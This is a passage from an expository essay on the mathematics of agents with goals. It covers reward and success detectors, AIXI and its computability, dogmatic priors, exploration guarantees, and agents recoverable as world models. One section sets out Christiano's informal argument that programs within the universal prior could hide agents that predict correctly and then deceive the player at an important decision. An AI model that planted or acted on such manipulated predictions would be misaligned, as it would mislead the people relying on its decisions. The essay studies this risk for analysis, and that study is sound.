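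Ordinary Bayesian updating still works if the detector scores the whole history, including the hidden signal. Both actions then get the maximum score in X, so the choice depends on Y. The player needs the special update only when ignoring the past and considering the chance of success from now on. Another fix, from McGregor and colleagues, is to redefine the environment so that success can happen at most once.

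The proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) include a case in which the wrong update makes a perfect policy worse. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the player has always chosen 0, but after the first success the environment requires 1. Always choosing 0 gives at least one success with probability 1. After one step, under ordinary updating, the chance of a future success is 13/16 if the player stays with 0 and 15/16 if the player switches to 1. Switching for good would reduce the overall chance of at least one success from 1 to 15/16.

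### Every deterministic policy is the best way to do something

McGregor and colleagues also asked which systems behave as if they had goals. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is uniquely optimal for some environment with a hidden success signal.

One half of the proof shows that a policy that sometimes chooses at random can't be the only best policy. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so one of them must do at least as well.

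For the other half, they take any deterministic policy and build an environment where each step has a 3/4 chance of success as long as the player follows the policy exactly. After the first departure, success is impossible. The policy therefore succeeds with probability 1, while any other policy has some chance of departing from it before its first success.

A chess program that resigns on move one is therefore the unique best player of some game, and so is a thermostat. This makes "pursues a goal" a very weak condition if it means only that some goal and some beliefs would make the behaviour optimal. McGregor and colleagues accept this and call the theorem a kind of "no-go" result for recognising agents by their behaviour alone. They doubt that explanations of the form "it believes it must do exactly what it does" are often useful, but their framework gives no way to rank one explanation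 above another.

The theorem is less of a problem for the restatement of "win this game", because the designer fixes the detector and the environment class before looking at any policy, and most policies are then not optimal. It is a problem when an observer can choose both the goal and the environment after seeing the behaviour.

Limits on the player also change the result. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem, a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit but cannot remember passing the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. Turning off at each exit with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so the only optimal policy for a driver without memory is a random one.

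McGregor and colleagues also prove that, for any given policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well. This is slightly weaker than their statement that every environment has an optimal deterministic policy. The player with a single attempt that succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t fits their definitions but has no optimal policy, deterministic or not.

### When a goal reduces to adding up rewards

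Reinforcement learning usually replaces the detector with a reward at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this requires. They represent a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, and prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can express the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

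- Completeness: for any two distributions, one ranks higher or they tie.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. (This concerns probabilities, and is a different condition from Wyeth and Hutter's continuity.)
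- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u whose average gives the ranking. The fifth lets one build up u a step at a time. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, then

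u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount.

Expected success is an average of scores, so it satisfies the first four axioms for any detector. The fifth can fail. Suppose a player must make two different throws in two rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Paper is then a better second throw than rock if the first throw was rock, but a worse one if the first throw was paper. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or erase it, but can't reverse it. So no reward based on the latest throw alone can express this goal, although a detector that reads both throws can. A designer can repair the reward by adding a record of the first throw to each observation.

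Other goals violate an earlier axiom, so no detector can express them. A chess player might want the highest chance of winning, provided that the chance of losing is at most 10%. This player prefers a sure draw to a gamble with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing, because the gamble breaks the rule. If each option is mixed half and half with a sure draw, the first is still a sure draw, but the gamble becomes a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. The rule allows that, so the player now prefers the mixed gamble, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained decision problems in general, where an agent maximises one expected sum while keeping another above a threshold.

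Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people often violate the classic axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction means the experiments don't count against the theorem, but it doesn't establish that people's goals satisfy the axioms.

### "Eventually", "always" and finite experience

Temporal logic is another way to write a detector. Its operators, such as "next", "eventually" and "always", specify when a condition must hold. "Eventually checkmate" gives 1 to a history that contains a checkmate, and "always keep the queen" gives 1 to a history in which the queen never leaves the board. If play has no last round, a finite history can confirm an "eventually" goal but never refute it, and can refute an "always" goal but never confirm it.

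This matters for a player who has to learn the environment by trial and error. Suppose the player can practice in two rooms but must then choose one and stay there forever. In one room a bell rings each minute with probability one in a billion, and in the other it never rings. The goal is for the bell to ring eventually, which is certain in the first room and impossible in the second. Yet a million minutes of practice has at most a 0.1% chance of revealing which room is which. For any fixed amount of practice, the bell could be rare enough that the player would probably not hear it.

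With the goal "the bell rings within an hour", the same ignorance is harmless. Both rooms are almost certain to fail, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by less than one in ten million. If the bell rings often enough for the choice to matter, this will become clear during practice.

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that, among goals written in temporal logic, a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after limited experience only for those that are always decided within some fixed number of steps. In 2023 they showed that such a guarantee is possible for any uniformly continuous objective. When there are finitely many actions and observations, uniform continuity is the same as Wyeth and Hutter's continuity. A deadline or a discount therefore ensures both that an optimal policy exists and that a learner can get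 close to it.

A player with a prior over the possible rates of ringing can still maximise expected success in the two rooms, but it can't have a guarantee that covers every rate.

### Recovering the environment from a capable agent

The construction starts with a model of the environment and produces a policy. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the environment's probabilities can be worked out from an agent's choices, provided the agent can be queried and reliably achieves enough temporal-logic goals.

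Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. It takes a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

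Suppose one wants to know the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. One offers the agent a bet on repeated trials of a in s. It can take one first action and then needs s′ to follow at most k times, or take another first action and then needs s′ to follow more than k times. Its first action reveals which outcome it treats as more likely. With 20 trials and P = 0.35, a perfect agent switches sides when k is around 7, and 7/20 is the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

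√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 51 | 0.006 |

Even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events because the error can be large relative to the probability. In the last row it may be six times the probability, so the agent could be badly wrong about the event and still meet the conditions. The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that agents optimizing only the result of their next action need no model.

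They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The agent "contains" a model only in the sense that its choices determine the model, and it need not consult one when it plans. This result is compatible with the theorem that every deterministic policy is optimal for something. McGregor and colleagues let the observer choose both the goal and the environment to fit a single policy, whereas Richens and colleagues take the goals as known and assume that the agent does well at them in the real environment.

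Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may randomize its choices, provided that its failure rate is below 1/2. The error then still shrinks like 1/√n, though the bound is looser. The limit is 1/2 because an agent that tossed a coin between the two sides of every bet would always have at least half the best chance of success, yet nothing could be learned from its choices.

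The agent also doesn't need to see the state, even if it gets the same observation everywhere. The goals still refer to the real states, and after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until the trials have happened, so it needs its knowledge only for the first choice. Cifuentes points out that the result fails for goals stated in terms of observations, and might fail if delay were penalized.

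Simpler bets also work. The original method uses goals that combine a huge number of sequences, but Cifuentes has the agent choose between just two, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the probability of success P is 0.3, a perfect deterministic agent prefers one success (0.3) to four failures in a row (0.24), but prefers three failures (0.34) to one success. These two choices are enough to show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error shrinks like (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound.

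None of these theorems covers a program whose only goal is to win at chess, because they apply only to agents that are competent at many different goals. A single game of chess also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, since captured pieces don't come back. If the opponent learns from the player's moves, the probabilities of its replies change over time, which breaks the assumption that they stay fixed.

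## Proofs about a prior over every computable environment

A player who lists the possible opponents by hand may leave out the actual one, and no evidence can then add it to the list. In the chess example, White listed only three opponents. A more cautious player could list every opponent that a computer program could imitate. There are infinitely many of these, so the player can't give them all the same probability and needs a rule for dividing it among them.

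### Weighting programs by length

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed such a rule in 1964. It weights each program by the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A program of n bits therefore has weight 1/2^n, and every extra bit halves the weight. No complete program in the language can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Hutter treats the result as an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

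Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has thrown rock twice, and only three programs fit those throws. The program lengths in this example are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

| Opponent's program | Length | Prior weight | Probability after two rocks | Probability after three rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Two rocks, then a paper, repeated | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.20 | 0 |
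| Rock for 50 rounds, then scissors | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The 9-bit program stays at 3% until round 51. If the opponent throws scissors in that round, that rules out "always rock" and leaves only the 9-bit program. So the player gives a complicated opponent a low weight at first but can still come to believe in it.

In the full prior, infinitely many programs produce any given behaviour, and the behaviour's weight is the sum of theirs. The length of the shortest one is the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, K, so the behaviour has a weight of at least 1/2^K. K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be large enough to affect what a player does.

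### AIXI

In 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined this prior with the alternating chain of maxima and averages. In round k, the resulting agent, AIXI, takes the action aₖ that achieves the first maximum in

max over aₖ, Σ over oₖrₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over oₘrₘ, of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 1/2^ℓ(q)

where the last sum covers every program q that answers the actions a₁…aₘ with the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The terms mean the following:

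- q is a program that plays the part of the environment. It reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q).
- The last sum is the total weight of the programs that fit a whole history, including both the rounds already played and the imagined ones. A program that contradicts anything the agent has seen drops out, so the formula needs no separate step for Bayes' rule. (Dividing by the weight of the history so far would change every action's value by the same factor.)
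- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last round, m.
- The alternating max and Σ before the rewards work as they did for a short list of opponents.

The programs are deterministic, but the formula also covers opponents who choose at random, because a weighted mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce their probabilities.

Hutter wrote that this theory "formally solves the problem of unknown goal and environment". A footnote defines a formal solution as a rigorous definition that picks out the solution uniquely. Zermelo's definition of a winning position solves chess in the same sense, but it doesn't help anyone choose a move. The goal is "unknown" because AIXI isn't told what earns a reward and has to learn this from the rewards it receives. A designer who only wants to win a particular game can put the success detector D back in place of the sum of rewards.

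The designer still has to choose m, and the choice can change how the agent behaves. Hutter imagines an agent that can take n² days of holiday after n days of uninterrupted work, with a reward of 1 for each day off. If it has 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it has 10,100 days, it should work for 100 first. The longer its life, the later it should stop working, so an agent with an endless life never stops, like the player who always waits one more step.

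### Learning a game from its results

Hutter applies the theory to two-player games such as chess. Every reward is 0 until the game ends, when a win gives 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An illegal move can count as a loss that ends the game.

If an agent knows the rules and knows that its opponent is perfect, it plays minimax. Only the reply that is worst for the agent has positive probability, so every Σ in the formula becomes a min.

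AIXI, however, knows neither the opponent nor the rules. It needs to play many games, because the only informative reward in a single game comes at the end, too late to use in that game. In a discussion he calls "rather informal", Hutter predicts, without proving, how the learning might go. At first AIXI makes many illegal moves and loses, which soon teaches it which moves are legal. It then learns to recognise lost positions and the positions that lead to them, so it loses more slowly. Hutter remarks that in chess, holding out for 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master is already an achievement. Eventually AIXI wins a game by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will earn a reward. Once it has worked out all the rules, it plays minimax against a perfect opponent and can find and exploit the weaknesses of a weaker one.

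The learning would be slow. A game with three possible results gives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and only if the results are equally common. If describing the game takes 1,000 bits, the agent needs at least 630 games. A beginner loses almost every time, so its results are even less informative. If it wins 1% of its games and loses the rest, each result gives about 0.08 bits, and it needs more than 12,000 games. Hutter thinks that even noughts and crosses would need extra feedback to be learnable in a realistic time. He suggests marking each move as good or bad, with a standard that rises so that about half the moves pass, which would give close to one bit per move. But these estimates count only the rewards. The agent also sees its opponent's moves, which show how the pieces move and give some idea of the opponent's aims, so it might need fewer games.

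How games are scheduled can also change the goal. Suppose the agent has a fixed number of moves to spend across all its games, and a new game starts whenever one ends. A strong player wants short games, while a weak player wants long ones. If a strong player usually wins in 20 moves, then spending another 60 moves to win one game uses up the time for three other wins, and the player would do better to agree to a quick draw. An agent that maximises its total score will therefore sometimes turn down a win, even though each game has an ordinary test for success.

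### Predictions along the path taken

The best-established result limits the number of prediction errors. Suppose the environment is deterministic and its shortest program is 100 bits long. The total weight of the programs that fit the history starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 1/2^100, the weight of the true program, which always fits. Whenever the mixture gives a probability below one half to what happens next, the total falls by more than half. This can happen fewer than 100 times, however long the game lasts.

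If the environment is partly random, its probabilities must be computable. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Hutter extends this to environments that respond to actions. The player needs to know only that the environment's probabilities are computable, and the predictions converge faster for simpler environments.

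This guarantee applies only to the actions the player takes. Suppose one program draws every game of chess, and another, 3 bits longer, draws against 1. e4 but loses to 1. d4. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight. A player who opens with 1. e4 a thousand times gets a thousand draws, and since both programs predicted every draw with certainty, the ratio is still eight to one. The player can now predict the next 1. e4 game perfectly but knows no more about 1. d4 than before the first game.

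Good predictions therefore don't guarantee good choices, because choosing requires a comparison with the actions not taken. Hutter shows that good predictions would be enough, at least for an agent with a limited horizon, if the error about other actions were never more than a fixed multiple of the error about the action taken. But he concedes that some relevant environments violate this condition. AIXI may well try 1. d4, since finding a winning opening would help it win many later games, but with some priors it never tries that move.

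Acting can also take far longer to learn than predicting. In another of Hutter's examples, one action out of a large number is correct and all the others give no reward. A lock with a 20-bit code works this way. Somebody who watches others open it will be surprised about 20 times at most, because each surprise halves the weight of the remaining codes. But somebody who has to guess the code may fail 1,048,575 times, because each failure rules out only one code. No agent that starts without knowing the code can avoid this, including AIXI.

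### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior, so no other agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments, weighted by that prior. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that AIXI is optimal in this average sense and doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI, but AIXI already has the highest possible average. Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a weak one. McGregor and colleagues showed that even a program that always resigns is the unique best player of some game, so it is Pareto optimal too.

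A more useful guarantee would be that AIXI's average reward approaches the best possible in whichever environment it faces. Hutter uses a two-environment example to show that no agent can have this guarantee for all computable environments. In each environment, one first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to a reward of 0 in every later round. The two actions are swapped between the environments, so whichever one an agent picks, it gets no reward in the later rounds of one environment.

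The guarantee does hold for smaller classes. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any single policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, then so does the agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over that class. The proof uses a policy's shortfall, which is the amount by which its average reward in an environment falls below the best possible. If some policy has an expected shortfall of 0.0001 under the prior, the maximising agent's expected shortfall is at most 0.0001. If the actual environment has a prior weight of 0.01, the agent's shortfall there is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, because shortfalls in other environments can't be negative and offset it. As the number of rounds grows, the policy's expected shortfall goes to zero, so the agent's shortfall in the actual environment does too.

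Classes that meet the condition include slot machines with unknown odds, prediction problems and repeated games. If every game starts afresh, a bad opening loses one game at most. In the long run, a player with a prior over such opponents will do as well on average as one who knew the actual opponent from the start. An opponent who punishes one particular move in every later game doesn't fit this description, and brings back the problem of the irreversible first action. AIXI's class contains opponents of both kinds, so the theorem applies to a player with a prior over repeated games that start afresh, but not to AIXI with its full prior.

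### A definition that nobody can compute

AIXI's formula fixes an action for every history, apart from ties, but no program can compute these actions. The exact weight of a history depends on which programs eventually output it, and some programs never produce an output. One can run all programs in parallel for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when its output matches the history. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a short program, which carries a large weight, may still produce a matching output later.

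The probability of the next observation is one such total divided by another, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise, and the action that looks best can keep changing. Hutter described AIXI as computable only asymptotically. Jan Leike and Hutter made this more exact in 2015 by proving that no procedure produces a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's action. The guesses can fail to settle when two actions are equally good, because small changes in the estimates can endlessly switch which one looks better. They also proved that such a procedure exists for a player who accepts any action whose value is within a chosen margin of the best, though the player can't tell when the guesses have settled.

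Hutter also defined a computable version for a player with limited time, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per round. These programs are candidate players, not environments. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. It admits only programs that provably never overestimate their own value. In this sense AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits. But it excludes even an excellent program if no short enough proof shows that its estimates are never too high, and each round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Even if l is 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301.

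Another option is a "speed prior", which gives less weight to environments that take a long time to compute. *From AGI to ASI* mentions it as a way to make the agent computable, though still impractical. It would change what a player believes about chess opponents. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every variation is short, so Solomonoff's prior gives it considerable weight, whereas a program that plays like a realistic club player may be much longer. The speed prior gives the perfect player almost no weight, because its search would take longer than the age of the universe.

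### Predicting scores without modelling the opponent

AIXI predicts how the environment will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that instead predicts its own future reward directly. For each available action, AIQI estimates how much reward it will collect over the next H steps if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random.

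The predictions come from a mixture, as in AIXI, but the mixture is over rules for predicting scores instead of over environments. The score for an action isn't known until H steps later, so AIQI rotates through N separate predictors so that each receives the result of its last prediction before it makes another.

Kim and Lee prove that in every environment of the class, AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within any margin the designer chooses, with probability 1. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, and the designer accepts a shortfall of 0.1. AIQI then meets their conditions if it acts at random once in 1,000 steps, looks 66 steps ahead, rounds scores down to the nearest thousandth and uses 104 predictors. They also prove that under a prior over the same environments, AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within the same margin of the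 best possible, which AIXI achieves by definition.

AIXI doesn't have the guarantee for individual environments. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet this standard for margins below 1/4. AIQI can meet it because its random actions ensure that it never stops trying any action, so no action stays untested like 1. d4 in the example above.

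AIQI would make at least one random move in about 4% of 40-move games. The guarantee measures AIQI's shortfall against the best result still possible from wherever it has ended up. If a single action can ruin everything permanently, AIQI will sooner or later take it by chance, and will then count as optimal because nothing better is possible any more. This hardly matters for repeated games, but the guarantee has little value for a goal that allows only one attempt.

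The proof also needs a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must give positive weight to the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's own scores. This condition is circular, because those scores depend on AIQI's later choices, which depend on the mixture. Kim and Lee get around this with reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. AIQI therefore avoids the planning but still needs an oracle that no ordinary computer can provide.

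AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from records of another player's games. In an example adapted from Kim and Lee's proof, a sharp opening scores 1 if the player follows it up correctly and 0 otherwise, while a quiet opening always scores 0.3. The recorded player finds the right follow-up only 15% of the time. AIQI therefore learns that the sharp opening scores 0.15 on average and chooses the quiet one, although it would score 1 by playing the sharp opening correctly. AIXI avoids this mistake because it learns how the environment responds and can work out a better follow-up than the one in the records.

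## Proofs and arguments that the choice of prior can decide the result

AIXI's universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, so evidence can raise the weight of the true one. But the player gets evidence only about the actions it takes, and those actions depend partly on the prior. A universal prior can therefore still be an unsafe choice, because some universal priors lead the player to avoid the actions whose results would correct them.

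### The dogmatic prior

Suppose White plays an endless series of games against a beginner. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. White could easily win, but offers an early draw in every game, and the beginner accepts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a universal prior under which White keeps drawing forever.

The construction adds a punishing world to an ordinary universal mixture. The punishing world behaves exactly as the mixture predicts while White keeps to the drawing policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after White first departs from it. The punishing world gets weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, for a small ε. After rescaling, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 and 0.0099 if ε is 0.01.

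Departing from the policy earns nothing in the punishing world and an average of at most 1 per game in the other, so White values it at no more than 0.0099. Drawing is worth about 0.5 in both worlds, so White draws. Each draw is equally probable in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the weights. After a million draws, White is still 99% sure that playing for a win would earn nothing. White will reconsider only if the expected reward from drawing falls to around 0.01, for example because the opponent starts refusing draws and winning.

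The same construction works for any computable policy that is expected to earn more than ε. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes every policy equally good for a player with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, this prior amounts to tossing a fair coin at each step to decide whether to swap them, so the environment receives a random action whatever the player does. The construction requires a programming language in which every program is longer than m bits, which they consider unnatural.

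### Seven bits of bias

The dogmatic prior comes from an unusual choice of reference machine, the programming language that determines how long each program is. With ε at 0.01, an ordinary program needs only about 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. For someone who only predicts a sequence, this raises the limit on the number of errors by about 7, because the next symbol arrives whatever they predicted. But White never sees how the games it doesn't play would have gone, so the same 7 bits can make White lose half a point per game forever.

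Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language, so the problem can't yet be solved by requiring one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. Requiring short translations to and from some standard machine wouldn't exclude a dogma about a simple policy such as "do nothing", which takes few bits to describe. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard machine.

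*From AGI to ASI* defends the universal prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and says that AIXI implicitly resolves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. There is a good case for weighting programs by length, but it doesn't determine which programming language to measure length in. How much AIXI explores depends on its prior, and under a dogmatic prior it may not explore at all.

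### What is left of AIXI's optimality

AIXI has the highest average reward across all computable environments, but only if the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible average when the weights come from an ordinary universal prior. Conversely, for any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which "do nothing" scores within that margin of the highest possible average.

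Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever for A's action and 0 forever for B's, so B does worse than A there. This environment is always computable because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action.

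Asymptotic optimality, a more demanding standard, requires the player's shortfall against the best policy from its current position to shrink to zero over time. Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails to meet this standard in some computable environments.

A player who discounts the future can rationally stop exploring too early. Suppose a familiar opening always draws, and an untried one has a 1% chance of always winning and a 99% chance of always losing. Each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the new opening once has a 99% chance of losing half a point, an average loss of 0.495. If it wins, the player gains half a point in every game from then on, worth 5 points after discounting, but a 1% chance of that is worth only 0.05. The player therefore sticks with the familiar opening and never learns whether the new one wins. If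 each game instead counted 0.999 times as much as the one before, the 1% chance would be worth 5 points and the player would try the new opening.

The player's choice is optimal given its beliefs, which are not extremely dogmatic. More patience helps with this opening, but for any fixed discount, some chances are too small to be worth testing.

### Methods that explore more

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, occasionally makes a player act on unlikely hypotheses. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The player draws an environment at random from the posterior, follows the best policy for it, and then draws again. The player must follow each policy long enough to cover most of the discounted future, because a plan may yield its reward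 only at the end.

In the last example, the player would try the new opening after an average of about 100 draws from the posterior. Under the dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01, about one draw in 101 would come from the ordinary mixture. If the best policy for the drawn environment is to play for a win, White does so, and the first reward above 0 rules out the punishing world.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why this works by dividing the possible environments into three groups. If the player draws an environment whose best policy is also good in the true one, it does well. If it draws one that predicts too much reward, it gets less than predicted, and that environment loses weight. Environments that predict too little reward lose weight when the player follows a good policy and gets more than they predicted.

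Other methods add exploration differently. An optimistic player acts as if the most favourable environment that still fits the evidence were the true one. BayesExp follows the Bayesian policy but switches to bursts of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

| Method | Long-run guarantee | Main limitation |
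|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Expected shortfall goes to zero | No rate, and individual runs may still lapse |
| Optimism | Average shortfall over time goes to zero | Applies to a restricted set of environments |
| BayesExp | Average shortfall over time goes to zero | Explores even when it expects this to be very costly |
| Inq | Shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 | Needs a bounded planning horizon |

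*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the theorem they cited covers only deterministic policies, and Inq randomises. The 2019 paper left open whether any agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal with an unbounded horizon.

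Simpler exploration schemes can miss rare events. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider a player who explores at step t with probability 1/t. If an important feature appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the player will explore at those steps about once on average over its lifetime, and may never explore at any of them.

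### When mistakes cannot be undone

As with AIQI, a player who has ruined everything can still count as optimal under these guarantees. Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action brings almost maximal reward forever, and prove that, with probability 1, any event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to an agent with Inq's guarantee. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it stops getting recognisable chances to destroy itself.

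Such an agent must keep testing every course of action, because one it has neglected could still lead to a better environment. If each test of a dangerous action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 such tests.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues also prove that if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, the total reward lost by Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of rounds, under mild conditions on the discount. If mistakes can be permanent, the dogmatic player's caution may be correct. A player who keeps to the safe policy can't learn whether the punishment its prior predicts is real.

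Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. However, the approach requires a mentor who knows which risks to avoid, and the agent isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

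### Hypotheses that contain agents

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could mislead a player even if nobody chose a strange language. The argument is informal and relies on four premises:

- Short programs can describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life arises in some of them.
- A program that predicts a player's observations this way must also say where in its universe to read off the output. The inhabitants can work out which places are simple to specify and control what appears there.
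- Some inhabitants would want to influence players who use the universal prior, and could simulate those players' worlds to find out what they have observed.
- The resulting programs may be no longer than one that describes the player's own universe and locates the player's observations in it.

The inhabitants could then output correct predictions until an important decision comes up, and then output a false one. For example, if their program is 990 bits long and the straightforward one is 1,000 bits, theirs has 1,024 times as much weight, and this ratio stays the same as long as both predict correctly. The false prediction refutes their program, but only after the player has acted on that prediction. The theorem that limits the number of prediction errors doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't limit when the errors happen or how much they matter.

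The argument depends most on the fourth premise. One objection is that the inhabitants must choose among a huge number of players and histories, so specifying one target takes as many bits as the straightforward program needs. The reply is that they would target only players whose decisions matter a great deal, which leaves fewer to choose from, whereas the straightforward program must pick out one stream of observations from a whole universe without that narrowing. Nobody knows how long either program would be, so calculation can't settle the question.

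The third premise also seems doubtful, since the inhabitants would be using resources to influence a world they can never visit. Defenders answer that a few interested civilisations would be enough, and that they would need only a small fraction of a universe's resources. A third objection is that a speed prior would penalise simulating other worlds, because it takes an enormous amount of computation, but a speed prior would also penalise an accurate description of the player's own universe.

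In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests studying which simple laws lead to intelligent life and what that life would want. This knowledge might make it possible to design an "atheist prior" that excludes such hypotheses, though Kosoy expects this to be very difficult in practice. The problem arises because the universal prior includes every program, so a player who considers only three kinds of chess opponent doesn't have it.

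### Minimax regret

Another response is to keep the list of environments but drop the weights. Regret is another word for a policy's shortfall in an environment, and minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the earlier chess position, with a draw worth 0.2, the regrets are as follows:

| Policy | Perfect player | Club player | Beginner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
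| Settle for a draw | 0 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Play X at once | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Play Y at once | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Quiet move, then X or Y depending on the reply | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Of these four policies, minimax regret selects the quiet move, as expected success did, but without assuming how common beginners are. It also ranks the quiet move above settling for a draw, while ordinary minimax ranks the two equally.

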